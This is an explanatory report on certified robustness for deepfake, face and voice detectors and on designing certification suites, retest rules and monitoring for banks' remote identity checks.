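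Worst-case guarantees are hard to calculate because finding the exact worst case for a neural network is NP-hard, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes. The time needed can grow very quickly with the size of the network, so verification programs either compute an approximate bound or use much more computing power. The method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids analysing the network.

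### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* replaces a model's single decision with a vote:

1. The service makes many copies of the submitted photo and adds different random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. The model classifies every copy, for example as genuine or fake, and the most common answer becomes the decision.
3. From the votes, the service calculates a lower bound p₁ on the chance that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and an upper bound p₂ on the chance of the runner-up.
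4. The decision is then certain to stay the same for any change to the photo smaller than the radius R:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The formula measures a change by its *L2 size*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With only two possible answers, p₂ is 1 − p₁ and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁).

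The method works because a small change to the photo shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the votes can't change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out which model's votes would change most under a given shift, and showed that even for that model the winning answer keeps its majority up to the radius R. The proof holds for any model. They also proved that a larger radius can't be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

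Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a σ of 0.25, and p₁ is at least 0.99. Then R = 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each by

0.58 / √37,632 ≈ 0.003

That is about three quarters of one grey level on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker could instead change 100 values by about 15 levels each. The random noise is far larger, with a standard deviation of 64 levels.

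To establish with 99.9% confidence that p₁ is at least 0.99, a tester needs at least 688 noisy copies that all get the same answer. The radius grows slowly as copies are added, and 100,000 unanimous copies would raise it to about 0.95. More noise also enlarges the radius, but only while the model can still recognise what is in the picture. On ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories, the smoothed model of Cohen and colleagues was 67% accurate with a σ of 0.25 and 44% accurate with a σ of 1.

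In one test of randomized smoothing, certifying a single ImageNet photo took 110 seconds. Classifying a photo without certifying a radius took 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies, but for 12% of ordinary photos the vote among the copies was too close to give an answer. A bank using this method would have to ask customers to try again when that happened. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls computation time the method's main weakness.

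### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

Most image models do badly on noisy pictures, which keeps p₁ low and the radius small. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a diffusion model to denoise each copy before classifying it. The guarantee still holds because the proof treats the denoiser and classifier as one model.

The table gives the share of ImageNet photos that each method classified correctly with at least the stated radius:

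| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% |
| 1 | 37% | 54.3% |
| 2 | 19% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 12% | 13.1% |

The benefit nearly disappears at a radius of 3, probably because the denoiser has to invent details hidden by the heavy noise. A single denoising step worked better and ran faster than the full series a diffusion model uses to generate a picture. Even so, at the reported 1.5 seconds per image, a single graphics card would take about four hours to process 10,000 noisy copies of one photo.

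*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) returns to many denoising steps and adapts them to the photo. The proof adds up how much each step can reveal about the input. The method improved both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

These results may not carry over to deepfake detectors. A denoiser generates images, so it could erase the traces a detector looks for in a fake and leave its own traces in a genuine selfie. Accuracy at classifying everyday photos doesn't measure either effect.

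### Certificates for faces and voices

A face or voice matcher compares embeddings and has no fixed list of answers to vote on. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) adapts the method by averaging the embeddings of the noisy copies. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, developed a version for voices. If g is the average embedding, and c₁ and c₂ are the closest and second-closest enrolled voiceprints, the radius is

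R = σΦ⁻¹(φ), where φ = ½ + g · (c₁ − c₂) / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖)

When g is equally close to both voiceprints, φ is ½ and the radius R is zero. If the two voiceprints are at right angles and g coincides with c₁, φ is about 0.85 and R is about 1.05σ, or 0.0105 with the σ of 0.01 that Korzh and colleagues normally used. The radii in their experiments were mostly a few thousandths. With a radius of 0.004, the largest certified change, spread evenly over three seconds of speech, would alter each sample by less than the smallest step in volume that an ordinary 16-bit recording can store.

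Smoothing raised one matcher's equal error rate from 0.34% to 0.89%, and certifying a clip took 30 to 120 seconds. Known attacks succeeded only with changes much larger than the certified radius. The true safe radius may be larger than the certified one, or stronger attacks may exist.

The method certifies which of many enrolled speakers is closest to a recording, but a bank needs to compare the recording with one claimed customer. Korzh and colleagues state that the method can't directly certify this comparison, because there is no second voiceprint. A certificate for one recording also doesn't apply to the customer's next recording.

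For faces, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, did certify one-to-one comparisons, using a network that is *1-Lipschitz*: changing the image by some distance moves the network's output by no more than that distance. Suppose the output has length L before the matcher scales it to length 1, and has to turn through an angle γ before the decision changes. For angles up to 90 degrees, the attacker must then change the image by at least

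L × sin γ

This bound needs no noisy copies and has no sampling error. It is proportional to L, as is the radius of Paik and colleagues. The usual training method for such networks gave a face matcher a very small radius, so Paik and colleagues devised another to enlarge it.

*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) shows that the certificate covers changes to whichever form of the audio receives the noise, the sound wave or the spectrogram. The radii for the two aren't comparable. The size of a radius relative to the signal also depends on how loud the signal is. The same median radius of 0.008 was 84 decibels below the signal for spoken keywords and 91 decibels below it for everyday sounds.

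The two medians match because both equal the largest radius that 10,000 noisy copies can certify at that noise level, so they reflect the number of copies as much as the model. On a phone call, a bank can certify only the audio it receives. An attacker alters the sound before the phone network compresses it, and a small change made then could be larger by the time the audio reaches the bank.

### Why a radius does not cover a generated face or voice

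A deepfake is a newly generated image, not a slightly altered copy of a photo that the bank has certified. Even two selfies of the same person can easily differ by 20 grey levels per pixel value because the head or the light has moved. For a 112 by 112 colour image, that is an L2 distance of about 15, or 26 times the radius of 0.58 in the earlier example. A generated face that differs by 50 levels is 65 times the radius away.

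*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* tested generated faces against the certified matcher of Paik and colleagues. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the generated faces matched their targets 76% to 91% of the time across five groups of faces. The certificate remained correct because it did not cover these generated faces.

Four matchers with adversarial training accepted none of the generated faces in the same test. But at that false match rate they recognised only 13% to 52% of genuine pairs, compared with 84% for the certified matcher, so they would be of little use to a bank.

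A certificate can apply to a wrong answer. If a detector labels 99% of the noisy copies of a deepfake as genuine, the formula gives the same radius of 0.58 as for a real selfie. The certificate then guarantees that the detector will keep accepting the deepfake after small changes. Researchers therefore count a test photo as certified only if the detector's answer is also correct. A bank can't know whether the answer is correct when a stranger submits a photo.

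Some certificates measure distance differently. Perez (2023), in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, examines how far a face's attributes can vary before the matcher's decision changes. This is closer to what a generator does, but the guarantee depends on how the attributes are defined and still holds only up to a limit. Korzh and colleagues conclude that current methods can't certify speaker recognition against deepfakes. More generally, *Position* (2025) states in its subtitle that "Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security".

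### PV-VASM: a bound for one speech generator

Since no radius reaches from a genuine voice to a cloned one, Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, bound the share of a generator's output that a detector misses. Their method, PV-VASM, appeared in March 2026 and needs only the detector's scores:

1. The generator produces clips with varied texts and, where possible, varied voices and settings. The detector gives each clip a probability Z of being genuine, and misses the clip if Z is above ½.
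2. For any positive number s, the share of missed clips is at most the average of exp(s(Z − ½)). Every missed clip adds more than 1 to the sum behind that average, and every detected clip adds something above zero. This is a *Chernoff bound*.
3. The true average is unknown, so the method divides the clips into k batches of n, takes the highest batch average and divides it by a safety factor δ, which is below 1. The result is the bound A.
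4. The chance that A is too low is at most

[1 + n(1 − δ)²/c²]⁻ᵏ

Here c is the standard deviation of exp(s(Z − ½)) divided by its mean. The method estimates c from the same clips and adds a margin for error.

PV-VASM can also bound the errors caused by ordinary changes to a recording. Kushnir and colleagues took 300 real and fake recordings that the detector had classified correctly and made up to 20,000 altered versions of each. This is the share of recordings for which the bound on the detector's error rate was below 1%:

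| Change | Recordings with a bound below 1% |
|---|---|
| Removing frequencies above 2.5–3 kHz | 99.0% |
| Changing the volume by up to 10 decibels | 98.7% |
| Removing frequencies below 0.5–1 kHz | 87.3% |
| Changing the speed to between 0.75 and 1.35 times the original | 84.0% |
| Shifting the pitch by up to six semitones | 61.3% |
| Adding background noise | 38.7% |
| Adding room echo | 8.7% |

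The poor results for noise and echo don't necessarily mean that the detector made many mistakes. PV-VASM also rejects a bound if the chance that the bound is wrong is too high. The target for that chance was one in a million, but the averages in these two tests were about 18% and 24%, because the scores varied too much for the number of samples.

The bounds for speech generators were much weaker. The last column gives the highest bound that simply counting the missed clips could have produced for the original detector:

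| Generator | Clips | PV-VASM, original detector | PV-VASM, after further training | Counting misses, original detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vosk | 130,000 | 14% | 7% | At most 11% |
| Silero | 13,000 | 50% | 6% | At most 27% |
| CosyVoice | 20,000 | 52% | 27% | At most 49% |
| F5 | 200,000 | 40% | 23% | At most 37% |
| ElevenLabs | 3,000 | 33% | 20% | At most 20% |
| Finevoice | 5,000 | 14% | 7% | At most 9% |

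The further training used samples from the same generator. Five of the six bounds after training, and the original bound for ElevenLabs, miss the method's target for its chance of error. The worst of them has only about a 0.4% chance of being too low, by the method's calculation.

Kushnir and colleagues also tested two voice-cloning systems, this time calculating a separate bound for each reference recording. The bound was below 10% for 94% of recordings with XTTS-v2 and for none with F5. The detector's training data included some XTTS-v2 speech, which probably explains part of the difference.

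### Counting the misses instead

A plain *binomial bound* needs only the number of clips and the number the detector missed. Kushnir and colleagues don't report the second number, but their formula limits it. Each missed clip adds more than 1 to its batch's sum, so the share missed in the sample can't exceed δ × A. For Vosk, that is 0.75 × 13.5%, or about 10%. Even at that miss rate, a binomial bound with the same one-in-a-million chance of error would be about 11%, compared with 14% for PV-VASM. The same calculation gives a smaller bound than PV-VASM's for all six generators, before and after the further training.

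The gap could be far larger. Suppose a detector is always certain, giving every clip a score of 0 or 1, and wrongly accepts 2% of fakes. However many clips the laboratory tests, the Chernoff bound can't fall below

2 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 28%

With 20,000 clips, counting gives about 2.5%. A PV-VASM bound of 28% could therefore belong to either a poor detector or a fairly good one. Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty.

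When a sample contains no errors, PV-VASM reports a tighter bound on the error rate than counting errors does. For the filter that removes high frequencies, 97.7% of recordings had a bound below 0.001%, based on 20,000 altered versions of each. The binomial bound for 20,000 versions with no errors is 0.07%, and lowering it to 0.001% would take about 1.4 million error-free versions.

The extra precision comes from the estimate of c, which can't reflect a rare failure that never appeared in the sample. If the detector failed on one version in 5,000, a sample of 20,000 versions would have a 1.8% chance of containing no failures. The scores could then look almost identical, and PV-VASM could report a bound well below the true error rate. The chance of a wrong bound is supposed to be one in a million, far below 1.8%. The method also picks the value of s that gives the lowest bound on these samples,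 although the proof requires s to be fixed in advance.

For a laboratory that wants a bound on the miss rate, counting misses is simpler and safer. The detector's scores are still worth keeping, because a cluster of scores just below the threshold suggests that a small change to the generator could produce many more misses.

### Generators the detector has never met

Kushnir and colleagues present PV-VASM as a way to verify detectors against unseen speech generators. This holds only in a limited sense, because the laboratory must have the generator and draw thousands of clips from it, even if the generator is new to the detector. The resulting bound does not cover other generators or later versions of the same one.

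The bound also depends on how the laboratory samples the clips. Most of the texts in these tests came from Mozilla Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences. A forger who calls a bank uses different sentences, in a particular customer's voice, over a phone line. If those clips are harder to detect, the detector's miss rate can exceed the bound. The bank would also need to recalculate the bound if its detector uses a threshold other than ½.

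Most importantly, a forger can choose which clips to submit. If a detector misses 2% of a generator's clips, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 200 independent clips would pass. As with imitated writing, a forger who has a copy of the detector can find that clip in private. If he has only a similar detector, his selection would be less reliable but could still raise his success rate far above 2%.

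*PROSAC* (Feng, 2025) certifies image models under named perturbation attacks, which is a step towards covering attackers who choose their inputs. It proposes using these guarantees to meet regulatory requirements. The guarantees are more relevant to deliberate attacks than a bound on random samples is, but a regulator would still have to decide which attacks to name, and a forger can use one that isn't on the list.

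## Building a certification suite and keeping it current

A bank can buy certified products for nearly every part of a face check. Fewer certificates cover document checks, very few cover voice checks, and none cover chats with the bank's help desk. Anyone building a certification suite therefore has to know which evidence already exists and which tests to add.

### What the existing schemes cover

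Some schemes involve attacking a product to test it, while others audit how a company works. TS 119 461, a specification from the European standards body ETSI (2025), sets rules for identity proofing by *trust services*, companies that provide electronic signatures and similar services. The Kantara Initiative, a US-based industry body, certifies services against NIST's guidelines. The French agency ANSSI published the PVID rules in 2021 for companies that verify identities remotely.

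| Scheme | Threats covered | Who tests | Error rates public? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test to ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Fakes shown to the sensor | A laboratory the vendor hires | If the vendor chooses | The standard sets no period |
| FIDO biometric component (login) | Strangers and fakes, for face, finger, eye or voice | A FIDO-accredited laboratory | In FIDO's online database, if the vendor submits them | No fixed period |
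| FIDO face verification (proofing) | Strangers and fakes, including deepfakes shown to the camera | A FIDO-accredited laboratory | Overall rates, on the certificate | 3 years, plus 6 months' grace |
| CEN/TS 18099 test | Injected faces and other biometric data | A laboratory the vendor hires | If the vendor chooses | Depends on who issues the certificate |
| ETSI TS 119 461 | The whole proofing process, including staff | An auditor, using laboratory results for components | Not routinely | Audits at least every 2 years for qualified trust services |
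| Kantara, 2026 criteria | Whatever NIST's rules cover, including injection | An assessor | Not by Kantara, though NIST makes services publish some test results | 3 years |
| PVID | Remote identity services, including the provider's own systems | Evaluators under ANSSI's scheme | Not routinely | Set by ANSSI |

A buyer learns less from a scheme's name than from the certification level. The FIDO Alliance's component programme allows up to 15% of attacks with any one species to succeed at the lower levels and 7% at the higher ones. Its face programme has the same attack limits at both levels, but the laboratory checks the false acceptance rate for strangers against a limit of 1% at Level 1 and 0.033% at Level 2. ISO/IEC 30107-3 has no pass mark, so a product can be described as "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" even if it did poorly. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Comparison* (2022) adds that FIDO tests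 the full system, with ordinary users as well as attacks.

Published error rates also need sample sizes. The FIDO Alliance's (2024) Level 1 certificate for iProov's face check lists a false acceptance rate of 0.021%, a false rejection rate of 0.14% and an IAPAR of 0.00%, but not the number of people or attempts. The minimum test at that level has 25 people making ten genuine attempts each, and 0.14% of those 250 attempts is less than one rejection. The laboratory must have tested more people or estimated the rate in some other way, and a buyer would have to ask iProov which.

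### Where a certificate is a legal requirement

Most of these schemes are voluntary, but European trust services will soon need some of them. ETSI's specification requires tests against both injection and presentation attacks from the end of 2026. Biometric Update's *Unissey levels-up biometric injection attack detection certification* reports that qualified trust services, which have the strongest legal standing in the EU, are likely to need certificates at the high level for both types of attack. Auditors also check that a provider analyses current risks, including generative AI, and trains its staff, according to *What is the ETSI TS 119 461 standard?* by the certification company LSTI.

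A bank that only opens accounts isn't a trust service, so these rules affect it mostly through its suppliers. In its blog post *Jumio Competitors*, the vendor AU10TIX expects European anti-money-laundering standards to refer to the same verification methods, which would affect banks directly. The central banks of Vietnam and Malaysia are considering FIDO's face programme for their own requirements, according to Biometric Update's *Visions for future of digital identity verification converge around interoperability*.

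In the US, Kantara published criteria for NIST's new proofing rules in March 2026 and for the authentication rules later in the year. The criteria include injection attack detection. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* says that certificates issued under the previous revision stay valid until the next three-year assessment. A service that Kantara assessed in early 2026 could therefore remain certified until 2029 without an assessor checking it against the new injection requirements. A bank should ask which revision a certificate covers.

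It should also read the certificates themselves. Biometric Update's *Namirial obtains ETSI certification for remote identity proofing* describes a service built from separately certified components, but it reverses two of the standards, listing ISO/IEC 30107-3 for the injection defence and CEN/TS 18099 for the liveness check.

### The gaps

None of the seven schemes tests whether an impostor can deceive help desk staff by voice or text. ETSI's auditors can check that staff have been trained, but training records don't show how often those staff give an impostor access to an account.

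Voice has a little more coverage. FIDO's component programme tests voice products against recordings and synthetic speech, but it was written for logins on a customer's device. Cloned voices on phone calls require a different test, because the phone line removes much of the evidence of cloning.

ANSSI and BSI found no European standard for testing whether a remote check can spot a forged card. FIDO's face certificate doesn't cover document checks, which have a separate programme. The agencies also want a legal basis for assessment bodies to carry out enough tests. That matters because a private laboratory needs realistic forgeries, and in many countries making or holding a false driving licence is a crime.

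The largest gap is in testing the complete identity check. Even if the face certificate, injection certificate and document test are all sound, a forger can still get past the clerk who reviews failed applications. Even the FIDO Alliance's rules for products that combine several biometrics leave for future versions an obvious attack that combines a fake of one biometric with the attacker's own sample of another.

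### The Rally as a model of government testing

The DHS Rally filled part of the document gap because the government could supply forgeries that a private laboratory would struggle to get. Biometric Update's *DHS S&T announces new remote biometric identity validation rally* reports that DHS ran it with the Transportation Security Administration, NIST and the Homeland Security Investigations Forensic Laboratory. In 2025, the rally opened tracks for selfie matching, then documents, then liveness. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Launches Remote Identity Validation Rally* reports that DHS based its benchmarks on the results of a 2024 demonstration.

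Several features of DHS's RIVR are worth copying. Every product in a track faced the same attacks, which the vendors didn't choose. DHS set limits for attacks and for honest users together, so a product couldn't pass by rejecting everyone. *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) reports that in the document track, DHS used genuine and counterfeit cards, photographed them with smartphones and measured the error rates independently.

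But the Rally isn't a certification scheme. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometric Certification FAQ* says that DHS and NIST tests in general evaluate products for government uses and don't result in a certificate. Nobody has to retest a product after an update, and a vendor can keep quoting an old result.

Only some of the results have been published, too. The full document results from the 2024 demonstration never came out, according to Biometric Update's *DHS S&T invites applications for ID document authenticity track of RIVR*. Outsiders know which products did best in the Rally but not which did badly, so a bank can't check whether its supplier was among the weak ones.

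Kimery reports that in September 2026 DHS extended the Rally to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. DHS is taking applications in stages for document validation, selfie matching, attack detection and a new activity, sharing deepfake data. Sharing could help a great deal because laboratories and small vendors have trouble getting current fakes. But DHS will need to keep some generators out of the shared collection so it can use them for scoring.

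According to Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), the last round of document testing ran from July 2025 to January 2026. At that pace, the extended Rally won't produce results until well into 2027. By then, forgers may have replaced the generators used in the tests.

### An example suite: scope

Suppose a bank opens accounts through a phone app and a web page. Applicants photograph an identity document or read its chip, then take a selfie. A clerk reviews the applicants the software rejects. Existing customers can phone the bank, which compares each caller's voice with a stored voiceprint, or use a chat service that combines an LLM with human staff. The numbers in the suite below are illustrative.

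The security target should cover every person and system that can open an account or give someone control of one, including the clerk, the help desk and the web page for people with old phones. It records the software version, every threshold and the supported phones. Break-ins to the bank's servers and dishonest employees are out of scope.

Then the bank writes down its claims, each with a type of attacker and a limit on that attacker's success rate. It can take the limits from its threat model. In the earlier example, bulk fraud with invented people was profitable above a success rate of 0.5%, and a targeted attack was profitable above 2.5%, so those become the limits for complete applications.

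Existing certificates can replace some of the testing. Masks are expensive to make for many victims, so the suite accepts a current FIDO face certificate in place of its own mask tests, provided the product has the same version and threshold as when it was certified. The vendor must also provide the laboratory's full report.

### The attack library and pass rules

The library divides each kind of attack into *public* species, which vendors can study, and *sequestered* ones, which only the laboratory knows:

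| Part of the check | Public species | Sequestered species | Attempts | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces shown to the camera | 5 (prints, replays and deepfakes on screens) | 3 | 150 victims per species | At most 5 successes for any species |
| Injected faces | 5 (replays, face swaps, animated photos, invented faces) | 5 | 150 victims per species | At most 5 successes for any species |
| Documents | 6 (edited fields, swapped portraits and generated cards, each printed and injected) | 6 | 150 documents per species | At most 5 successes for any species |
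| Voice, over real phone lines | 4 (clones from short and long samples, injected and played aloud) | 4 | 150 victims per species | None; report the rates |
| Help desk, by phone and chat | 2 (a human impostor, with and without an LLM) | 2 | 100 requests to reset an account | No reset |
| Complete applications, invented people | Mixed | Mixed | 600 | No account opened |
| Complete applications, targeted victims | Mixed | Mixed | 120 | No account opened |

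Five successful attacks in 150 attempts support a claim of "below 7%" with 95% confidence, if the attempts are independent. FIDO allows ten successes. The stricter limit makes it more likely that a product fails by chance, especially since the first three rows contain 30 species. A product with a true rate of 1% for every species would still fail at least one of them about 12% of the time.

The suite therefore allows one retest per failed species, using new fakes against 300 new victims, and the fakes may succeed against at most 13 of them. The retest makes the rule slightly more lenient, because a product with a true attack success rate of 7% for a species has about a 4.5% chance of passing the first test and about an 8% chance of passing one of the two. Publishing both results lets buyers judge for themselves how much weight to give a pass on the retest.

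The rules for complete applications come from the break-even rates. Showing that attacks succeed less than 0.5% of the time takes about 600 attempts without a success, and showing a rate below 2.5% takes about 120. Each attempt needs a new face and a new document. Software can generate and submit applications for 600 invented people fairly cheaply, while the 120 targeted attacks take skilled work. Both numbers hold only for the mix of tools in the test.

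Voice has no pass mark because this bank doesn't let a voice match unlock anything. If the bank wanted to approve payments by voice, the five-in-150 rule would apply, and many products would probably fail it, judging by the evidence from unfamiliar generators. The help desk rule is strict because staff shouldn't be able to complete a reset without a recovery code or a new identity check, so even one reset in 100 requests means the procedure has failed.

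To test how often the check fails honest users, the laboratory recruits 600 people, including older people, and assigns 120 to each of five phone models. Some apply in dim rooms. At most 47 of the 600 may fail to pass the automated check within the permitted tries, which supports a claim that the failure rate is below 10%. At most 11 of the 120 users on any phone model may fail, which supports a claim of below 15% for that model. These limits are demanding, since few of the combinations that DHS analysed accepted that many genuine users. A bank that can't find a product to meet them may have to relax the rule and pay for more clerks.

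### What to publish and what to keep secret

The public part of the library describes each species and includes sample files and the scoring software, so that vendors can find most of their products' faults before paying for a test. It doesn't include instructions for making an injection work. Experts in the European Association for Biometrics are discussing a minimum international list of injection methods, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. That list would be a good starting point for the public part.

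As in the voice test, the sequestered generators should include one newer than the product and one much older. Every year, the laboratory moves about a third of the sequestered species into the public part and replaces them. Vendors get one scored attempt every six months, and the laboratory reports every attempt.

FIDO's component programme has a useful precedent for protecting old test data. A laboratory can retest changed software on the recordings from the previous test, but only if the vendor has never received them. The FIDO Alliance (2024) certification policy lets laboratories share recordings with vendors by agreement, although a vendor that receives them can no longer use this cheaper retest.

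### The adaptive testing budget

A fixed library of attacks can't include everything a determined attacker would invent, so the suite sets aside 60 person-days for testers to devise new ones: 25 for faces and injection, 10 for documents, 10 for voice, and 15 for the help desk, the clerk and the LLM in the chat service. Half of each allowance goes to a team that knows only what customers know, and half to a team with the developer's documentation.

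These results need a different kind of pass rule. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* (2025) describes two approaches that the new ISO standard has to combine. Biometrics specialists estimate how likely an attack is to succeed over many trials, while security specialists ask whether they got in. The suite uses the statistical approach for the library and the security approach for the adaptive work, where the product fails if the team finds a repeatable attack rated substantial or lower on the ISO/IEC draft's points scale.

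The draft's scale is meant for injection attacks. Using it for voice or a help desk goes beyond that purpose, and two laboratories would probably disagree at first about how many points to assign. They could reduce the disagreement by scoring the same ten or so example attacks and comparing their reasons.

A product gets credit when an outer defence stops an attack. In *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article in Biometric Update, iBeta's staff also say that what matters is whether the whole system stops the attack. The suite still runs a second round with the outer defences switched off, as in the injection test.

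### The laboratory's report

The full report goes to the vendor and to any bank that uses the product, under a confidentiality agreement. It contains:

- the exact version, thresholds, phones and fallback routes, with the date of the test
- attempts, victims and successes for every species, including failed first tests
- honest users refused, by phone, lighting and demographic group, with confidence intervals
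- the person-days spent on adaptive attacks, the team's skills and knowledge, and the points for each attack that worked
- images that the system couldn't process, in a separate column
- everything the laboratory left out, such as a document type or an operating system.

Fakes that the system fails to capture need a separate column because FIDO counts them as unsuccessful attacks. If the vendor has a robustness certificate, the report should state which inputs the certificate covers, and the laboratory should still run every test in full.

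A two-page public summary should give the worst result for each part of the check, its sample size, the share of honest users refused and the expiry date. The laboratory also keeps a log of every attempt, with the time, the tester, and the expected and actual outcome. FIDO already requires such a log and can ask to see it if questions come up.

### When to test again

A FIDO face certificate lasts three years, with six months' grace to complete a new one. The iProov certificate from July 2024 runs until January 2028, including that grace period. If there is a significant software update or a vulnerability is discovered before the certificate expires, the vendor has to submit an impact analysis, and FIDO decides whether the product needs another test. The policy doesn't require a retest when a new generator comes onto the market.

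The example suite adds one, along with several other triggers:

| Event | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes a model or threshold | The laboratory repeats the attacks and honest-user tests for that part | Before release |
| A phone model reaches 5% of applicants | The laboratory tests honest users and device checks on it | 60 days |
| A new generator becomes widely available | The laboratory tries it on 150 victims | 30 days |
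| An attack's rating falls to substantial or lower | The laboratory repeats the attack and suspends the certificate if it still works | 14 days |
| A forger gets in by an unknown method | The laboratory reproduces the attack and rates it | 14 days |
| A year has passed | Full test with new sequestered species | Before expiry |

Small updates are hard to certify because a vendor may change its detector every week. A full laboratory test each time would be unworkable and would discourage vendors from fixing faults. For small changes, the vendor could instead run the public attacks itself, while the laboratory runs the sequestered ones automatically on a sealed copy of the product. People would need to return to the laboratory only when the vendor changes how the app captures faces or documents.

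The rule on falling ratings requires the laboratory to keep a list of successful attacks that were too difficult to count at the time, and to rescore them every six months with the tools then available. The app attack in the earlier example fell from high to basic, and under a three-year certificate nobody would have been required to check for the drop. iBeta's David Yambay describes the same effect under CEN/TS 18099 but sees it as an advantage, because the scoring method stays usable as technology changes. He is right about the method, but a certificate already issued doesn't change when the attack ratings do.

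Banks need to know quickly when a product's certificate is suspended. FIDO gives a vendor at least 30 days' notice before suspending a certificate, and revokes it if the suspension lasts more than 180 days. It removes a suspended product from its public list but doesn't announce the suspension. A bank should therefore check the list automatically, and its contract should require the vendor to report a suspension notice on the day it arrives.

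### Monitoring and incident reports

Between tests, the bank can use test accounts to send known fakes through its live service every month. Suppose it sends 20 fakes of one species and investigates if two or more succeed. If the true success rate is still 1%, this raises a false alarm in under 2% of months. If an update has pushed the rate up to 20%, the bank has a 93% chance of noticing in the first month. A smaller rise, say to 5%, would usually go unnoticed for several months.

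The bank should also watch the share of honest users its software refuses, by phone model and app version. A sudden jump after an update often means the camera software has changed. The bank has to trace fraud back from known cases. When a customer reports a loan she never took out, or an account turns out to belong to nobody, staff retrieve the original application and record which checks it passed. This can take months, and the bank will never find every case, so it can't use the count as an error rate.

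An incident report should reach the vendor and the laboratory within three days. It should include the attack route, the checks the forger passed, the software versions and, where the law allows, the media used in the attack. The laboratory should then warn other banks that use the product, without naming the victim or the bank that was attacked. Without such a rule, each bank has a reason to keep attacks quiet.

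### Objections to certification

Vendors pay the laboratories that test their products. FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Certification Process Overview* says that the vendor chooses a laboratory, works with it on the test plan, and pays FIDO a fee before receiving the certificate. FIDO limits the conflict of interest by approving the plan before testing and reviewing the report afterwards, and it audits the laboratories. But a laboratory known for strict adaptive testing could still lose customers to a more lenient one. A scheme can remove the incentive to be lenient by assigning laboratories at random while vendors still pay, but this requires enough laboratories. Biometric Update's *BixeLab joins FIDO Face Verification program, certifies Aware* says that only three worldwide have US government accreditation to evaluate biometric systems. Until there are more, a second laboratory could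 repeat a sample of each test.

Another worry is that publishing attacks helps attackers. Keeping a general description of face swaps out of a test report would hardly slow forgers down, because they already share a great deal. In Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*, Chris Allgrove of the test laboratory Ingenium mentions online communities that explain how to deliver injection attacks, one of them with 45,000 users. The worry is stronger when a report identifies the attack species that works best against a named product, because a forger then knows exactly what to try. The public summary should therefore give the rate and the broad class, such as "injected face swap", and only the confidential report should name the generator. Banks still need the rate to compare products, which buyers could not do when the 2024 document results stayed unpublished.

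Cost is a more serious problem for small firms. At $1,500 a day, the adaptive work alone would cost $90,000 a year, not counting the recruitment of volunteers. FIDO responds that a vendor can show one certificate to many customers and take part in fewer separate trials. Ten banks that use the same product could also split the $90,000, although each would still have to test its own clerks and help desk. A cheaper level for low-risk services, with the public library and no adaptive attacks, would also help, as long as the certificate displays these limits prominently. Some firms will still be unable to afford the full suite. That may be acceptable for services that open bank accounts, because when a check is weak, the people whose identities forgers steal bear the losses.

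Finally, tests go out of date quickly. Allgrove of Ingenium, which sells injection tests, says that the assurance from such a test fades and that laboratories must repeat it regularly. The results for new generators support him. Standards change slowly. The ISO/IEC committee circulated its first injection draft in April 2025, and iBeta expects publication in 2027. A suite can avoid some of this delay if the standard defines the method and a separate document lists the attacks, which laboratories update every few months. Old tests remain partly useful because forgers keep using cheap methods, and a product that a replayed video can fool is vulnerable regardless of what the newest generator can do.
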